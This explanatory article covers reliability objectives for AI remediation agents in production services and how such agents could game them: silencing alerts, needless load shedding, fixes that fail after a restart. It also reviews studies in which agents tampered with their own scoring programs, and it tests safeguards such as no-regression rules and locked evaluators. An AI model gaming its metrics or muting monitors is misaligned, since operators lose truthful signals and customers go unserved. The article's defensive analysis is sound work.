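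The underlying mistake is to use the reply, which the service controls, to decide which requests count. A stronger definition uses only what the client sent, for example by counting every properly formed request from a signed-in customer. The monitoring system can apply it when the request arrives, before the outcome is known. Reporting the number of excluded requests beside the success rate provides a further check. If daily exclusions rise from 100 to 2,000 on the day that errors fall by 1,900, someone should review the excluded requests.

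This strictness means that abusive or broken clients will sometimes use up error budget through no fault of the team. The definition therefore has to be open to change, with a record of who changed it. Google recommends documenting each objective's authors, reviewers and approvers, the reasons for its numbers, and the date of its next review.

A badly defined objective can still pass review. Google advises comparing the objective with independent signs of trouble, such as support tickets. In its example, one day brought 40 tickets and no loss of error budget, while another brought five tickets and used 10% of the budget. Both days deserve investigation, but only the first could indicate gaming, because users complained while the objective showed no problem. Tickets arrive late and many have nothing to do with reliability, so they are more useful for auditing the objective than for triggering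 alerts.

### Testing a repair after a restart

Better indicators won't expose a repair that works for an hour and then stops working. *Incident-Arena* checked for such repairs by restarting the service or repeating the fault's trigger, and found that 40% of the failed runs included a repair that didn't last. Of the defences that change how operators judge a repair, this one has the best direct evidence.

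In production, a restart can interrupt users and remove capacity. An operator can reduce the risk by moving traffic away from one copy of the program, restarting that copy, and then sending it a share of real requests. The load matters as well as the restart, because a service may appear healthy only when traffic is low. Removing servers while keeping traffic constant is an inexpensive way to raise the load in a test environment, according to Yanacek. He warns that this doesn't replace a full test, since the services that the tested one depends on receive no extra traffic.

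A restart can also hide a fault without fixing it. Restarting a program that leaks memory frees the memory, and the program then runs well until the memory fills again, so a short check can miss the leak. If a fault returns at random, once an hour on average, the chance that a check lasting t hours misses it is e^(−t), which is about 95% for a three-minute check and 5% for a three-hour check. The incident can stay open in the background during a long check while the agent works on something else, which avoids keeping people waiting three hours for every repair.

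### Limiting what an agent may change

Some restrictions are old and simple. Google, for example, advises operators to give every autoscaler a minimum and maximum size and an off switch that on-call engineers know how to use. A fixed limit on how many requests a load shedder may refuse could bring the overload back, so it is safer to page someone when refusals pass a threshold and let the shedding continue.

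Language-model agents can choose from a much wider range of actions, so researchers have proposed checking each one before it runs. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) place a simulated copy of the system between the model and production. The model ranks several possible repairs, and the simulation estimates each one's "blast radius", meaning how much of the system it could disturb. Low-risk repairs run automatically, and a person reviews the others. This reduced collateral damage to 5.2%, from 25.6% when the model's choices were carried out directly. The system recovered in 87.4% of cases, and recovery took about eight seconds longer.

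*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) argues that choosing a repair should be separate from deciding whether to carry it out. Even familiar repairs can do harm. Restarting a service can corrupt work held in memory, and rolling back a healthy copy removes capacity just as demand rises. The proposed decision considers reversibility as well as blast radius. A survey, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), similarly divides permitted actions into low-risk ones with a well-tested way to undo them and high-risk ones such as database schema changes. In *AOI* (2026), one component of the agent has read-only access for diagnosis, and another has controlled permission to make changes.

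These designs are better suited to preventing accidents than to preventing gaming. Raising an alert's threshold doesn't disrupt any servers and takes seconds to reverse. It would be among the safest actions available if judged only by blast radius and reversibility, so an automatic gate might approve it immediately. A list of permitted actions therefore needs a separate category for anything that affects monitoring, even if it looks harmless.

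### Stratus's no-regression rule

Stratus has a more formal safeguard, which Chen and colleagues call transactional no-regression. It is supposed to let an agent experiment on a failing system without leaving it worse than before. The rule depends on a single number:

severity = w₁ × (number of alerts) + w₂ × (number of agreement violations) + w₃ × (number of unhealthy machines)

The agreements are the service-level agreements made with customers. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity. Each attempt at a repair then goes through five steps:

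1. The mitigation agent takes a lock, which stops Stratus's other agents from changing the system.
2. It records the current state of the system and its severity.
3. It carries out its plan, using no more than 20 commands.
4. It calculates the severity again.
5. If the system has not crashed and severity is no higher than before, the change stays. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest, until the system is back in the recorded state.

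No attempt can finish with a higher severity than it started with, so no series of attempts can either. Severity may still rise during an attempt. In one example, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so Stratus keeps the change. In another, a faulty software image raises it from 15 to 24 and then 30, so Stratus restores the original state, with a severity of 15. The guarantee applies only to the state between attempts, so users still experience the higher severity until the rollback.

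The guarantee also requires an exact undo. Stratus refuses any command it can't reverse, and it makes some commands reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It can't recall an email or cancel a payment sent during a failed attempt, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when outside systems are involved. The lock covers only Stratus's own agents, so a human engineer working at the same time could also invalidate the guarantee.

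The tests described earlier partly support the undo step. On AIOpsLab, Stratus solved 69.2% of the problems with undo and retry but 23.1% with retry alone, apparently because failed attempts left the system in a state that made later attempts harder. The test had only 13 problems, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. Undo made no difference on ITBench, where restarting pods accounted for eight of Stratus's nine successes.

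But the rule is only as sound as its measure of severity. Suppose that every weight is 1 and that a system has three alerts, one agreement violation and two unhealthy machines, for a severity of 6. Repairing the cause of one alert reduces severity to 5, but so does deleting the alert, and the rule allows either change to stay. If a later attempt restored the deleted alert, severity would rise from 5 to 6 and the rule would require removing the alert again. The rule would also allow a change that deleted two alerts and broke another machine, because severity would still fall from 6 to 5.

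Retries add to the risk, and Stratus allows up to nine after the first attempt. If each attempt had a 2% chance of lowering severity without helping users, ten attempts would produce at least one such result 18% of the time.

Chen and colleagues report no case of Stratus deleting an alert. Stratus blocks commands such as deleting a whole group of resources or opening an interactive session, but the published list does not mention alert rules. Even if it deleted an alert, Stratus would still have to pass a separate test for stopping, which includes simulated user requests. The no-regression rule would be stronger if severity depended on failed user requests, counted by a system that the agent couldn't change, because deleting an alert would then no longer lower severity.

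### Keeping the measure out of the agent's reach

Experiments on other kinds of work give some idea of how much this separation helps. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked agents to improve machine-learning models for three tasks: judging credit risk, classifying images and detecting sentiment in sentences. The scoring program was in the agent's workspace, where the agent could edit it. The agents had instructions to improve the score, with no suggestion of tampering.

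In about half of the runs, agents tried to change the scoring program or how it reported its result. Locking the evaluator prevented any tampering from succeeding, because an untouched copy outside the workspace calculated the score. The median run took 25–31% longer with the lock. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, full protection added only about 2% to the run time, so most of the extra time seems to come from agents that kept editing and testing.

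The 50% figure is a poor guide to current agents. Atinafu and Cohen used two small, old models, TinyLlama and a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen. They also split their runs equally between two agent set-ups, so one set-up could account for nearly all the attempts. A changed scoring program also doesn't prove that the agent meant to cheat. The lock's effect is more convincing than the rate because it doesn't depend on why an agent edited the program.

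Even with the evaluator locked, scripted attacks designed to test what was possible could still obtain the hidden test data in every run. Blocking access to the data prevented this but did not protect an unlocked evaluator, so both protections were needed. The equivalent mistake in operations would be to lock the alert rules while letting the agent relabel the requests that the alerts count.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 larger models, all from 2025 or earlier, on multi-step tasks such as processing data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution. The share of runs in which a model exploited a weakness in the evaluation ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman then added four defences, separately and together.

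| Defence | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random variation in intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Less access to files | 4.1% |
| Strict grading outside the agent's workspace | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Of the four defences, moving the grading out of the agent's reach helped most, but it alone stopped less than half of the exploits. If the defences had worked independently, about 1.3% of runs would still have contained an exploit. The actual figure was lower, so the defences seem to have covered different weaknesses. They did not make honest work noticeably harder, since the models completed 82.8% of the tasks with all four defences and 83.2% with none.

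When Thaman made tasks harder, raising the median number of tool calls needed to complete them honestly from 12 to 23, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Two models that had been at zero rose to 1.8% and 1.2%. Those two increases are too small to be reliable individually, but the overall pattern is clear. An operator who tests an agent's restraint on easy faults may therefore get too favorable a result. Reading the agent's reasoning would help only partly. Among models that showed their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, so a reader could miss the other 28%.

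For a live service, separation means storing indicators, thresholds and alert rules where the remediation system's credentials can't change them. The agent can still propose a change for a person to approve, as Kiro does at Amazon. Waiting for approval slows useful maintenance, and a faulty alert may keep waking people until someone approves the correction. One compromise is to let the agent mute an alert for an hour while the underlying count continues and the mute appears in the incident record.

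Separating an agent from the measurements used to judge it has limits, even when the permissions are right. The program that reports errors often runs inside the service, so an agent could stop the reports without changing any alert rules. Counting requests at the load balancer and treating missing data as a fault would solve most of that problem. Stray credentials are another danger. At PocketOS, a coding agent found a token with access to the company's whole hosting account. Protecting the measurements also doesn't prevent an agent from refusing traffic, so refused requests have to be counted correctly too.

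### An objective for a checkout service

Suppose an online shop wants 99.9% of payments to succeed over 28 days, and an agent repairs faults in the checkout service. The table gives a weak version of this objective and one that is harder to game.

| Part of the objective | Weak version | Hardened version |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Payment requests, except those that receive a code from 400 to 499 | Every press of the Pay button, with automatic retries as part of the same attempt |
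| What succeeds | Any reply with a code from 200 to 299 | A correct result on the customer's screen within two seconds |
| Latency | 99% of successful replies within two seconds | Already part of success |
| Source of the data | The server's log | Reports from browsers, compared with the load balancer's and payment company's records |
| Alert rules | The agent can edit them | The agent can propose edits |
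| End of an incident | The alert clears | The alert clears, and the repair survives a restart and fresh traffic |

A correct result is one order with one charge, or an accurate message that the bank declined the card. Refusals, timeouts and attempts with no recorded result all count as failures.

Suppose the service can complete 100,000 payments an hour and normally receives 80,000 attempts. Below its limit, it completes every payment it accepts on schedule unless there is a fault. The next table compares four hours of operation. The last column shows what the hardened score would have been if the remediation system had done nothing.

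| What happens | Attempts | Paid correctly and on time | Weak score | Hardened score | Hardened score with no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest repair: errors affect 20% of attempts until the agent fixes the cause after six minutes | 80,000 | 78,400 | 98% | 98% | 80% |
| Necessary shedding: demand exceeds capacity, and the service refuses 40,000 attempts with code 429 | 130,000 | 90,000 | 100% | 69% | Under 1% |
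| Needless shedding: the service refuses 3,000 attempts with code 429 to keep latency low | 80,000 | 77,000 | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Silenced alert: errors affect 4% of attempts, and the agent raises the alert threshold from 1% to 5% | 80,000 | 76,800 | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The weak version of the objective gives load shedding a perfect score during both the surge and the ordinary hour. Under the hardened version, shedding raises the score during the surge and lowers it during the ordinary hour, so a controller has the right incentive in each case. The honest repair gets the same score under both versions, so the hardened version doesn't penalize it.

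Silencing the alert also scores the same under both versions, because changing a threshold doesn't affect any payments. Under the weak version, the alert clears and the incident closes while 3,200 customers an hour fail to pay. The problem would eventually show up in the monthly figure. The hardened version's restriction on access is the only measure that catches this case promptly, because the agent can't change the threshold and the alert keeps firing.

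The strict score may still seem unfair to the people who run the service. At normal traffic, the service receives about 54 million attempts in 28 days, so a 99.9% objective allows about 54,000 failures. Refusing 40,000 attempts during the hour of shedding was the right decision, but it uses about three quarters of that budget. A team that expects blame for those refusals might set its shedding limit too high, or look for a reason to call them ineligible.

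The refusals were real failures for customers, but accepting every request would have been far worse. The wait in the queue would have passed two seconds within the first seven seconds of the surge, and only about 240 of the 130,000 attempts would have succeeded on time. The record should include the 40,000 failures because they are the best argument for buying more capacity. Any leniency should apply to the consequences of missing the objective. Google recommends a written policy on what a team does when its error budget runs out, and the shop's policy could call for more servers after a surge instead of a freeze on new releases.

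The team also needs to tell the two kinds of shedding apart without working out what would have happened otherwise. It could do this with Amazon's count of false positives, which are requests that a server refused despite having spare capacity. The count would be close to zero during the surge and 3,000 in the ordinary hour. At 3,000 an hour, needless shedding would use up the whole error budget in 18 hours.

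The hardened version still misses problems that occur before a customer presses Pay. If a fault hides the Pay button, or an agent removes it to relieve a struggling server, attempts stop and no failures are recorded. The shop could start the count when a customer opens the checkout page, but it would then count some customers who simply changed their minds as failures. An alert on an unusual fall in completed orders would be a better first step, provided the agent can't edit the alert.
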